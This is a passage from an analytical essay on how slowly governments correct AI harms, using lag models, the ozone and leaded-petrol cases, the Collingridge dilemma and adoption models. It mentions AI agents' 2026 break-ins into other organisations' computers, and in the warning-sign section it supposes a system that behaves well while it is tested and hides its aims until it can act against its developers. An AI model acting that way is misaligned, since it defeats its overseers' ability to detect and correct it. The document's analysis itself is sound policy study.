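California and New York have passed narrower laws more quickly. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The delay is longer if counted from the introduction of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 took effect 23 months after that earlier bill was introduced. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes.

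| Rule | First proposed | Takes effect | Months from proposal | Months from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | June 2023 | August 2025 | 26 | 32 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 37 |
| EU ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes | March 2026 | December 2026 | 9 | 48 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 49 |
| EU high-risk duties, sensitive uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 60 |
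| EU high-risk duties, regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 | 68 |

California moved much faster than the EU from proposal to effect, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied five months earlier than California's law, SB 53. The European Commission, though, could not enforce those duties until seven months after SB 53 took effect.

The content of the rules explains much of the difference in speed. The fast rules require companies to publish, report or stop doing something. Under the high-risk duties, companies must show that a product meets detailed requirements, which takes standards and, for some products, approved inspectors. A state can therefore get a law sooner by requiring less of companies. Incident reports shorten the perception lag for the next harm, but they do not make a model safer by themselves.

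State laws are also less secure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so a company planning for 2027 had to consider that a judge might strike down a law it was preparing to follow.

### The ozone treaty

International agreements are not always slower than other rules, even though they need the consent of many governments. The best-known example is the protection of the ozone layer. *Limits to Growth* uses it as a case of overshoot, in which chemical companies produced more chlorinated chemicals than the upper atmosphere could safely absorb.

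In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 based on this theory, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987. It entered into force in January 1989, and its first limits on CFCs took effect that July.

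The 28-month figure makes the response look faster than it was, because governments had already signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the scientists published their discovery. Much of the agenda-setting and some of the drafting had therefore happened while the evidence was still mostly theoretical. The treaty took 13 years counting from the 1974 hypothesis. The Protocol also lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without each government ratifying the change, and they soon turned the planned cuts into a complete phase-out.

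CFC production had been rising by about 10 percent a year before 1974. At that rate, it would grow by about a quarter during a 28-month delay. A harm that doubles every four months would grow 128-fold in the same time.

A prompt treaty could not repair the ozone layer quickly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A 2022 assessment backed by the United Nations expected ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066. Governments took about four of the roughly 81 years between the discovery of the ozone hole and that date to agree on limits and put them into effect. For AI, institutions may account for most of the response lag, since a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day. Making institutions faster would then help more than it could have helped the ozone layer. This does not apply to models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall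 the copies.

### Laws that already apply

Measuring the lag from the proposal of a new AI law leaves out older laws that already apply to AI. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and an employer who discriminates does not escape the law by blaming software. Liu accepts that a lag in governance does not mean an absence of regulation.

Existing law can also work quickly. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data under a privacy law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later with clearer information and new ways for users to object. About five months passed between ChatGPT's release and the restored service, a shorter lag than for any new law in the table.

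But an old law helps only with the harms and people it covers. For example, the European Union notes in the preamble to the regulation banning AI systems for sexual deepfakes that the conduct may already violate criminal law and that victims keep their remedies under national law. But criminal law mostly applies to the person who makes or shares a picture, while the new ban also applies to a company that supplies a system without reasonable safeguards, and one such company can serve millions of users.

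The agents' break-ins in 2026 fit existing law even less well. Computer misuse laws generally require someone to have intended the intrusion or known about it, and OpenAI says it did not intend the attacks on Hugging Face or Medicare. Victims can sue for compensation only after they learn what happened and can prove who caused it, so any perception lag also delays lawsuits.

Older laws may also need updating before they fit AI. The EU's product liability rules dated from 1985 and did not mention software. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a revision that clearly covers it, and the new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, 50 months after the proposal. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI on the same day but abandoned it in 2025. There may be no existing law that covers the loss of entry-level jobs, since a company that decides not to hire juniors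 usually breaks no rule.

The objection therefore holds for familiar wrongs with an identifiable human offender. It is weaker for harms that come from a model's own behaviour and hardly applies to gradual economic change, so the lags in the table matter most in those two cases.

### Has AI policy oscillated?

AI policy since 2023 seems to have swung back and forth, as can happen when corrections come late. Governments first moved towards restriction. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and a few days later 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England.

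In 2025 governments moved away from controlling AI. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February, and the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November. After the break-ins of 2026, demands for control returned. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

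We can learn little from the timing of these swings, because with only two peaks and several lags to choose from, it's easy to find one that fits. A loop at its stability limit takes four times its lag to complete a swing, so the roughly 35 months between the peaks would imply a lag of nearly nine months. That is close to the 11 months between ChatGPT's release and Biden's order. But the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and a lag that long would imply a swing of 13 years.

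The order of events is evidence against delay as the main cause of the postponement. In Meadows's example, the car dealer cuts her orders after too many cars have arrived. In 2025 most of the EU's restrictions had not taken effect, and the high-risk duties had never applied to anyone, so nobody could have measured whether they were excessive. Companies had begun to pay for preparation, and the preamble to the Omnibus says the burden was heavier than expected, but it attributes this to the late standards and authorities. This delay did contribute to the postponement by making the rules hard to follow, but it did not involve the feedback from harm that drives the swings in the model.

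Elections explain the American reversal better than lags do. Trump's party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. If Biden's party had won, the order would probably have survived, even with the same lags. Elections explain the Commission's change less well, because it had the same president before and after the 2024 European elections, although the new Parliament was further to the right.

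In Europe, the fear of falling behind economically seems to have mattered more. Niestadt describes the Omnibus as part of a deregulation campaign that drew on a competitiveness report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister. The Commission also proposed relaxing rules on data and cybersecurity the same day, and delays in AI policy cannot explain those changes.

The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. It may well have shaped the law, but no side got everything it asked for, judging by the requests in Niestadt's briefing that can be compared with the final text. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 and got them, although the Commission had already named both as the latest possible dates. It also wanted existing systems to have a year to start marking AI-generated content, but the Commission proposed six months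 and legislators allowed four months. Telecommunications companies asked for the high-risk duties to begin a year after the standards were ready, but did not get this. Consumer and civil society groups opposed the plan to stop registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and legislators kept a simplified form of registration.

The car dealer faced only one change in sales, but the demands of 2026 followed new events. AI developers kept releasing more capable models, and their agents broke into other organisations' computers. A government can reverse its policy in response to a new event even when no feedback is delayed. Changes of government, worries about competitiveness and new incidents explain the policy changes better than delay does, though delay probably made the reactions later and less suited to the problem.

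Better evidence could separate these explanations. If AI policy changes direction at the same time as environmental or financial policy, general politics is the more likely cause. If it changes direction in countries where the government stays the same, elections cannot fully explain the change. Records of debates would show whether legislators account for the expected effect of rules already on the way before they ask for more, as good players of the beer game account for orders that haven't arrived yet.

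Events in Europe may soon test the delay explanation. If legislators respond to the break-ins of 2026 with new laws that take effect a year or two later, companies will face them at about the same time as the postponed high-risk duties. If the explanation is right, companies will then complain about the combined burden and legislators will postpone or weaken the rules again, even though the next European elections are not due until 2029. If the rules take effect in 2027 and 2028 without another reversal, that would be evidence against the explanation.

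## The Collingridge dilemma and the cost of waiting

Delay in correcting a technology does more damage if the technology becomes harder to change in the meantime. David Collingridge, of Aston University's Technology Policy Unit, built *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) around this problem. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Later writers call the early difficulty the information problem and the later one the power problem.

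*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts one of Collingridge's examples, the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the demand for oil. By the time these effects were obvious, other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

The power problem involves interests as well as costs. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the problem to "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and want it to continue. The information problem can also depend on who has the information. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, points out that a technology's developers may know about effects that nobody else does. OpenAI, for example, knew about the Medicare intrusion for weeks before it told the Australian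 agency.

### Lead in petrol

Collingridge also studied lead in petrol. In the 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to prevent engine knock. According to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*, the compound's inventor, Thomas Midgley, washed his hands in it in front of reporters in October 1924 to show that it was safe, although he had recently spent months recovering from lead poisoning. At a one-day hearing in 1925, many experts warned that the additive would damage health. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that an alcohol additive worked equally well and that experts considered it cleaner.

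The scientist Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead for decades. He had studied workers in the lead industry and concluded that lead was harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. People in British cities had between 10 and 25. Kehoe had also found up to 15 in rural Mexicans living far from any industry, so he regarded such levels as natural and safe. Another scientist, Patterson, put the natural level at about 0.2, which would mean that city dwellers had 50 to 125 times the natural amount of lead in their blood. Collingridge used the name "Kehoe problem" for the danger that a few experts come to dominate a field.

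McEvoy (1979), in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised, found too little evidence to settle whether lead harms children's intelligence. He warned that if governments waited for proof, any harm might be irreversible. He therefore calculated what each possible measure would cost for a given reduction in blood lead, so that a government could treat that cost as an insurance premium.

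By then lead was part of a large industry. By his figures, petrol additives took about 262,000 tons of lead in the United States in 1968, a fifth of the country's total consumption. Removing the lead would affect both refineries and engines. In a history of leaded petrol, Sutton recounts that an official British report in 1980 still endorsed the view that lead from petrol was not a significant health problem. Countries began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Europe finished around 2005, 80 years after the hearing. Newman, in *The end of the world's leaded petrol era*, writes that companies kept selling it for decades after the evidence had become incontrovertible.

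The case fits the power problem better than the information problem. In 1925 nobody knew how much harm low doses did, but experts already had good reasons for concern and a substitute was available. They could not stop the industry even while it was still small.

### When correction stops being worthwhile

The bather in Meadows's example can turn the tap as easily after ten minutes as after one, so her delay affects only the water level. When a technology is becoming entrenched, delay also makes the correction itself harder.

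Suppose a technology causes $10 million of harm a year and would cost $20 million to replace at the start. Replacing it then would prevent $200 million of harm over the following 20 years. Now suppose firms keep building on the technology, so the cost of replacing it doubles every three years. It reaches about $64 million after five years and $200 million after ten. From then on, a government that looks 20 years ahead would do better to tolerate the harm, even though the harm is widely known and has not decreased.

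If the harm grows too, this date moves. Let $R$ be the initial ratio of preventable harm to replacement cost (10 in the example), $T_K$ the doubling time of the cost and $T_H$ that of the harm. If the government values the harm at its current yearly level, correction stops being worthwhile after

$$t^{*} = \frac{\log_2 R}{1/T_K - 1/T_H}$$

If the harm doubles every six years, the ten years become 20. If it doubles faster than the cost of correcting it, correction is always worthwhile, though it gets more expensive every year. Entrenchment is therefore most likely to make a harm permanent when the harm is steady or grows slowly, as with bias in hiring software that firms have built into their procedures.

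### Collingridge's remedy

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with what Collingridge proposed. He expected people to make mistakes about new technologies and did not think better forecasts would solve the problem, so he wanted them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

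A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if they can put it right quickly at little expense. In other words, the perception lag and the response lag should both be short, and so should the bill for the correction, which Collingridge called the control cost. Genus and Stirling describe several ways he suggested to achieve this:

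- Develop several technical options, so that society doesn't depend on one.
- Build many small units instead of a few large ones.
- When nobody knows what a correction would cost, choose options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out to be a mistake.
- Choose technologies whose performance suffers little from a wrong decision.

Collingridge also described signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. These signs are useful early on because a planner can check for them without knowing what will go wrong.

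Forecasts can themselves create entrenchment. Collingridge called this the hedging circle and used electricity as his example. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they assume high growth in demand and build large power stations. Plentiful supply then encourages people to use more electricity, which makes the forecast seem right. Saving energy or building smaller plants looks riskier, although it would leave more options open.

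Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money. Building many small plants instead of a few large ones loses the savings that come with size, and a firm that keeps two technologies going pays for both.

### A matter of degree

Croy objects that Collingridge's remedy needs the predictions that his dilemma rules out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it or cleaning it up, so nobody could have known which design would be cheapest to correct. They also couldn't have decided how much to spend on flexibility, since the mistakes might have turned out to be trivial. In an emergency, such as the search for an AIDS treatment, a faster but less flexible approach may be reasonable.

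Collingridge answered that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with its surroundings. This works for comparing options, since a plant that takes two years to build is easier to abandon than one that takes ten, whatever goes wrong. But it does not establish how much extra to pay for the two-year plant, so Croy is right on that point.

Croy also argues that both halves of the dilemma are matters of degree. People could predict the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908, and for most technologies, the state of knowledge is somewhere between complete ignorance and understanding that comes too late. The history of leaded petrol supports him, since experts foresaw some of the harm and governments eventually removed an entrenched product. It also shows how much harm can occur before governments act. Croy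 recommends that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct, which is a more modest proposal than Collingridge's.

Genus and Stirling defend Collingridge's remedies but find gaps in his account of power. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could influence decisions against stronger interests. Such interests would also obstruct his remedies, since a company that profits from being hard to replace has little reason to change that.

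### What becomes entrenched in AI

How easily someone can correct an AI system depends first on who holds its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did in Italy, but it cannot recall published weights. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards. The developer can still withhold the next version. This limits the harm if people soon stop using the old one, but a criminal may need only the old one.

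Other things become entrenched more slowly. No common measure exists for any of them, so the speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| What becomes entrenched | How fast | What someone can still withdraw | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | as soon as others download them | future versions | every copy |
| Dependence of users and firms | months to years | access to a hosted model | changed habits and procedures, lost skills |
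| Data centres and power supply | years | money for sites not yet built | buildings, grid connections, debts |
| Political influence | years | subsidies and exemptions, if legislators agree | organised interests |

Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy but may be hard in practice. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, but most were trying something new and would have lost little if it had disappeared. A firm that has rebuilt its customer service around a model would lose far more. If firms also stop training juniors for five years, they can't reverse the decision by hiring people with five years' experience, because no one will have it. Acemoglu and Lensman, two economists at MIT, give the example of schools, where it may be impossible to go back once pupils use language models everywhere, even if the models clearly harm learning.

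Liu expects the suppliers of computing power and models to gain control even where thousands of separate businesses use their products, because barriers to entry and switching costs protect the suppliers. AI-run robots may spread more slowly than software, since each site needs capital, safety certification and changes to the way people work. That gives overseers more time, but the same spending makes the robots harder to remove later.

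Data centres have most of the features that Collingridge warned about, including large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. A hedging circle could also develop, in which companies build for the demand they forecast, then have to find uses for the added capacity in order to pay for it, and those uses seem to confirm the forecast. However, a data centre can run many models, so it entrenches AI use in general more than any particular model.

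The choice of technical design may be harder to reverse. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that competition concentrates research on a few kinds of model. If one of them later proves harmful, the alternatives may be too far behind to use. He compares this with nuclear power, where early military requirements favoured reactor designs that were not the safest or most efficient. He proposes public funding for neglected designs, which closely resembles Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

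Political influence is the kind of entrenchment that is hardest to put a date on. Companies and workers that depend on AI have an interest in protecting it, and governments can develop the same interest. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that rivalry between states makes the dilemma worse, because states use national security to justify subsidies and export controls, and they learn less from one another's regulation. The argument is plausible, but Shen offers no measurements. The law can also protect existing systems, as the AI Act does through its exemptions for older ones.

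### Two models with opposite advice

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines when the risk of irreversible adoption means society should adopt AI slowly. In its model, every sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be dangerous, each sector using it has probability $\eta$ of being unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

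Society learns about the danger simply by waiting. Let $\mu$ be the current probability that the technology is dangerous and $\lambda$ the rate at which a real danger would reveal itself. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

A planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector adopt the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

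Here $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the qualities of the old and new technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$ their growth rates, $\alpha$ the usefulness of the new technology in that sector, $\delta$ the damage it could do there and $\rho$ the planner's discount rate. The left side is the immediate gain from adoption. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with a dangerous technology, which consists of the old output the sector gives up and the lasting net damage.

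The formula implies that if the damage is large, faster growth of the new technology eventually makes slower adoption optimal. As $g_N$ approaches $\rho$, the last fraction becomes very large because the damage grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. A short delay also sacrifices little compared with the benefits still to come. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

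In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent initial probability of being dangerous, a real danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors that adopt the technology cannot switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 percent, adoption should start after about 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should start after about nine years, and full adoption should take almost 60. The faster-growing technology should therefore be introduced earlier but take much longer to spread.

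These dates depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at the start. If it were 50 percent better, about 12 percent of sectors could adopt it immediately under the same formula, and adoption would be complete in about 29 years at the lower growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Their finding that private firms adopt too quickly depends less on the numbers, because it holds whenever firms bear only part of the damage they cause.

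They also assume that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In Gans's two-period model, by contrast, a harm may come to light only if people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls this learning by doing, as opposed to "lab learning" from tests. A planner who can undo adoption should then adopt faster, because early use reveals the harm.

### A two-period example

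Suppose using an AI system everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that the system is harmful, in which case using it everywhere also causes damage of 40 per period. Partial use reduces the benefit and the damage proportionally, and the two periods count equally. The expected net gain from using the system everywhere is $10 - 0.2\times 40 = 2$ per period.

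In the first case, people can stop using the system after one period. If they use it everywhere, they gain 2 on average and learn whether it is harmful. With a probability of 80 percent it is safe and brings another 10, so the expected total is $2 + 0.8\times 10 = 10$. If they wait and the harm can only be discovered through use, they learn nothing and gain just 2 in the second period. If tests can reveal the harm without use, waiting brings 8, which is still less than 10.

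Now assume that adoption is permanent. Use everywhere brings only 4, because nobody can act on what they learn. If tests reveal the harm, waiting still brings 8 and is clearly better. If only use reveals it, the best choice is to adopt the system for some uses and not others. With a share $x$ of uses in the first period, and the same chance $x$ of discovering a real harm, the total is

$$V(x) = 2(1+x) + 6x(1-x)$$

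The last term is the value of learning. With probability $0.2x$, people discover the harm and avoid a net loss of 30 on the remaining uses. The total is highest at $x = 2/3$, where it is about 4.7.

| How people learn of the harm | They can undo adoption | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | adopt everywhere: 10 (waiting brings 2) | adopt for two-thirds of uses: 4.7 (waiting brings 2) |
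| Through tests | adopt everywhere: 10 (waiting brings 8) | wait: 8 (adopting everywhere brings 4) |

Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify waiting. The advice changes to "wait" only if adoption is permanent and people can learn about the harm without it. In reality they learn in both ways. If tests detect a real harm with probability $s$ and use can still reveal what they miss, the best share for permanent adoption is

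$$x = \frac{2-3s}{3(1-s)}$$

as long as $s$ is below two-thirds. With tests that detect half of all real harms, people should adopt the system for a third of its uses. Only if tests detect at least two-thirds should they wait completely.

Learning can even justify using a system that is expected to do more harm than good at first. In this example, the average gain in a single period becomes negative once the probability of harm exceeds 25 percent. If people can learn through use and stop, adoption is still worthwhile up to 40 percent. If adoption is permanent, the limit is about 29 percent, and then only for about two-fifths of uses. (Gans's manuscript of January 2024 prints different formulas for these limits, but the figures here follow from its payoff equations.)

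The perception lag weakens the case for learning through use. Gans assumes that people learn whether the technology is harmful after one period. At a 30 percent probability of harm, use everywhere loses 2 per period on average, while one period of use after that discovery is worth $0.7\times 10 = 7$. If the harm takes three periods to show, people lose 6 to gain 7. If it takes four, they lose 8 and should not have started. Learning through use therefore suits harms that people notice quickly, such as offensive answers from a chatbot, better than slow ones, such as the loss of entry-level jobs, unless many periods of informed use will follow.

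An AI developer can ease the dilemma by offering a model on its own servers before publishing the weights, so that it learns from the model's use while it can still withdraw it. Some harms will remain hidden, because people cannot remove a hosted model's safeguards as thoroughly as they can with their own copy. Gans also calls for ways to make AI adoption more reversible, and in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

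The example also gives a value for Collingridge's flexibility, the ability to undo adoption. If people learn only through use, flexibility raises the total from 4.7 to 10, so it is worth 5.3. If tests reveal the harm, it is worth only 2. If people learn only through use but the probability of harm is 1 percent instead of 20, it is worth 0.3. Croy's objection therefore still holds, because the value of flexibility depends on the probability of harm, which is hardest to estimate when flexibility is easiest to secure.

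## Whether clear warning signs will come in time

Many people expect governments to leave AI alone until something clearly goes wrong and then to step in. The argument that this will be too late has four steps:

1. Authorities take strong action only after a clear warning sign.
2. Their action then takes the response lag, $\tau_r$, to have an effect.
3. The warning time, $W$, runs from the first clear warning sign to the point after which nobody can undo the harm.
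4. If $W < \tau_r$, the action comes too late.

The logic is sound, so a critic has to dispute the first step or show that the warning time is long. The first step has exceptions, such as the American ban on CFC sprays, which was based on a theory. A sign becomes clear only when someone able to act recognises it, so a perception lag delays the start of the warning time. The Australian agency had no warning of the intrusion into the Medicare portal until OpenAI's email arrived 84 days later.

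### Three harms with different warning times

Suppose criminals use AI to steal $100 million a month, and the monthly amount doubles every four months. They will have taken about $4 billion if a measure stops them after 12 months, and about $12.5 billion if it stops them after 18. The delay is expensive, but the measure still works, and governments or insurers can compensate the victims. The argument fails here because a fraud wave has no point of no return for society as a whole.

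*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a harm that is slow but possibly permanent. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence over both. If AI systems take over most of that work, institutions can neglect people's interests with little consequence for themselves. The warning time could be decades, but there may never be a sign that everyone accepts as clear, because each step, such as automating one more department, looks reasonable by itself. People who have lost influence also need longer to get a law passed, so the response lag may also grow, and a society that could act in time today might be too slow in ten years.

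The paper contains arguments for this mechanism but no measurements of it. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they do little paid work but still have plenty of influence in most democracies.

In an abrupt loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop it. There might be days of warning, or none if the loss itself is the first clear sign. A system that could recognise a test might behave well until it no longer had to, and people would wrongly trust it because of its good record. With so little warning, only measures already in place would help. Nobody has observed such a loss, so every estimate of its warning time is based on argument.

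### Smoke that people can argue about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, doubts that a clear sign will come at all. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five out of eight groups of three did not report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

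Yudkowsky thinks people stay calm because they don't want to look panicky, and when they glance at the others, they see them doing the same. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it still gets people to leave. It works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expects no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as people. Sceptics can explain away every new achievement, and sometimes they are right. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Because of a selection effect, the first impressive tasks machines master are the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

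Experts may not see the event coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. On a panel of well-known AI researchers, most agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

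Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and plenty of people who said "fifty years" were correct. But Yudkowsky argues that a confident forecast feels the same to the forecaster whether it proves right or wrong. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard because companies pay them to do what is not yet easy, so their sense of difficulty cannot serve as an alarm.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns the approach of a new capability, and people may find it easier to recognise an accident. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* calls such an accident a "warning shot" and gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical example. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would instead be an achievement that people had widely agreed to treat as proof that AGI was near. Many had proposed chess, Go, art or conversation, but none was ever widely agreed on, and AI has since passed these tests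 without most people concluding that AGI was imminent.

### Covid as a rehearsal

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that even an accident would help much. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to practise on pandemic policy by campaigning for governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or dangerous in order to study it. He reasoned that if governments could not agree on that after Covid, they would never agree on AI, where whole industries profit from going ahead. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022), he judged that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" by October 2022.

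*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* takes a similar view of the pandemic, which it estimates caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths. Governments could have protected against the next one, for example by stockpiling equipment, monitoring wastewater and treating the air in buildings, but they did too little.

Covid is weaker evidence than it seems. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, so the pandemic was a clear warning about pandemics but not about gain-of-function research. Soares also judged the outcome early, since campaigners for a major reform normally expect it to take six to ten years, as one commenter on his post pointed out. In May 2025 an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, ended American federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and suspended it at home until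 new rules were ready. This fell far short of the global ban Soares wanted, and it came more than five years after the pandemic began. That lag supports the too-late argument better than "approximately nothing" does, because it suggests that governments can respond to a disaster but may take years.

Other commenters listed warnings that did lead to strong action. The United States reorganised its security after the attacks of September 2001 and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Companies and governments repaired their computers before the year 2000, and astronomers track asteroids, although no disaster had occurred first in either case. One commenter suggested that governments respond best when the harm is sudden, could affect the decision-makers themselves and has an available remedy. A break-in by an AI agent meets these conditions fairly well, but a gradual loss of influence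 is not sudden and has no obvious remedy.

### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky that people rarely wait for fire alarms, even in fires. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) describes a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stayed where they were, even though an alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester burned in 1979, everyone in the eight-floor building got out except ten people who died in the restaurant, where some had wanted to finish their meals.

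Grace thinks that when alarms do work, they mostly work by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, and giving people an impersonal reason to leave. In a school or a dormitory, someone in authority has also decided in advance that everybody must go outside. People built these alarms, and Grace sees nothing to stop people from building some for AI.

In Grace's account, concern usually grows in steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. She finds this pattern in climate change, the ozone hole and genetic engineering, where a few worried scientists started a debate that led to the Asilomar conference of 1975. None of these cases had a moment when everyone agreed. Hiroshima may have come closest to such a moment, but the United States still bombed Nagasaki three days later.

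Grace concedes that fear of embarrassment slows this process and that the process does not look obviously equal to the challenge. Her reply weakens the first step of the too-late argument, because people start to act before the evidence is clear, but it does not show that they will finish in time. Yudkowsky treats the reaction as a sudden change that nobody will set off, while Grace treats it as gradual, in which case the outcome depends on its speed.

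### Whether small accidents come first

A more hopeful view is that gradual progress will produce small accidents before large ones, since an AI system able to do minor damage should exist before one able to do irreversible damage. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) describes a small accident that served as a warning. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that stopped about a tenth of the early internet within 24 hours. Nobody had a plan for such an event, and the American defence research agency created the first computer emergency response team in response.

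How much small accidents help depends on the response lag. Suppose they happen at random at a rate $r_s$, and irreversible disasters at a rate $r_c$. If society starts to respond at the first small accident, it finishes before the first disaster with probability

$$P = \frac{r_s}{r_s+r_c}\,e^{-r_c\tau_r}$$

The fraction is the chance that a small accident comes first. The exponential is the chance that no disaster follows during the response lag.

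Once small accidents are fairly common, a faster response improves the chance of acting in time more than even more frequent accidents would. Suppose a disaster would occur once in 20 years on average, small accidents are ten times as frequent, and society takes four years to respond to a warning. Society would then have a 74 percent chance of responding before a disaster. If small accidents were a hundred times as frequent as disasters, the chance would rise only to 81 percent. With the original accident rate, cutting the lag to one year would raise it from 74 to 86 percent.

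The formula is biased toward the view that clear warnings will come in time. It assumes that the small accidents have the same cause as the disaster and that people draw the right lesson from the first accident. It also assumes a constant rate of disasters, though more capable systems would probably raise it. A system that hid its aims until it could achieve them would cause no small accidents that could serve as warnings.

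Even a clear warning may not produce agreement. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's commentary cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The danger was clear after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan's conditions, and effective treaties took another two decades and the Cuban missile crisis. Agreement may also fail to prevent harm if there are no binding rules. Most scientists already opposed creating babies from gene-edited embryos when a Chinese researcher announced in 2018 that he had done it, and China made it a crime only afterwards.

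### How much evidence to ask for

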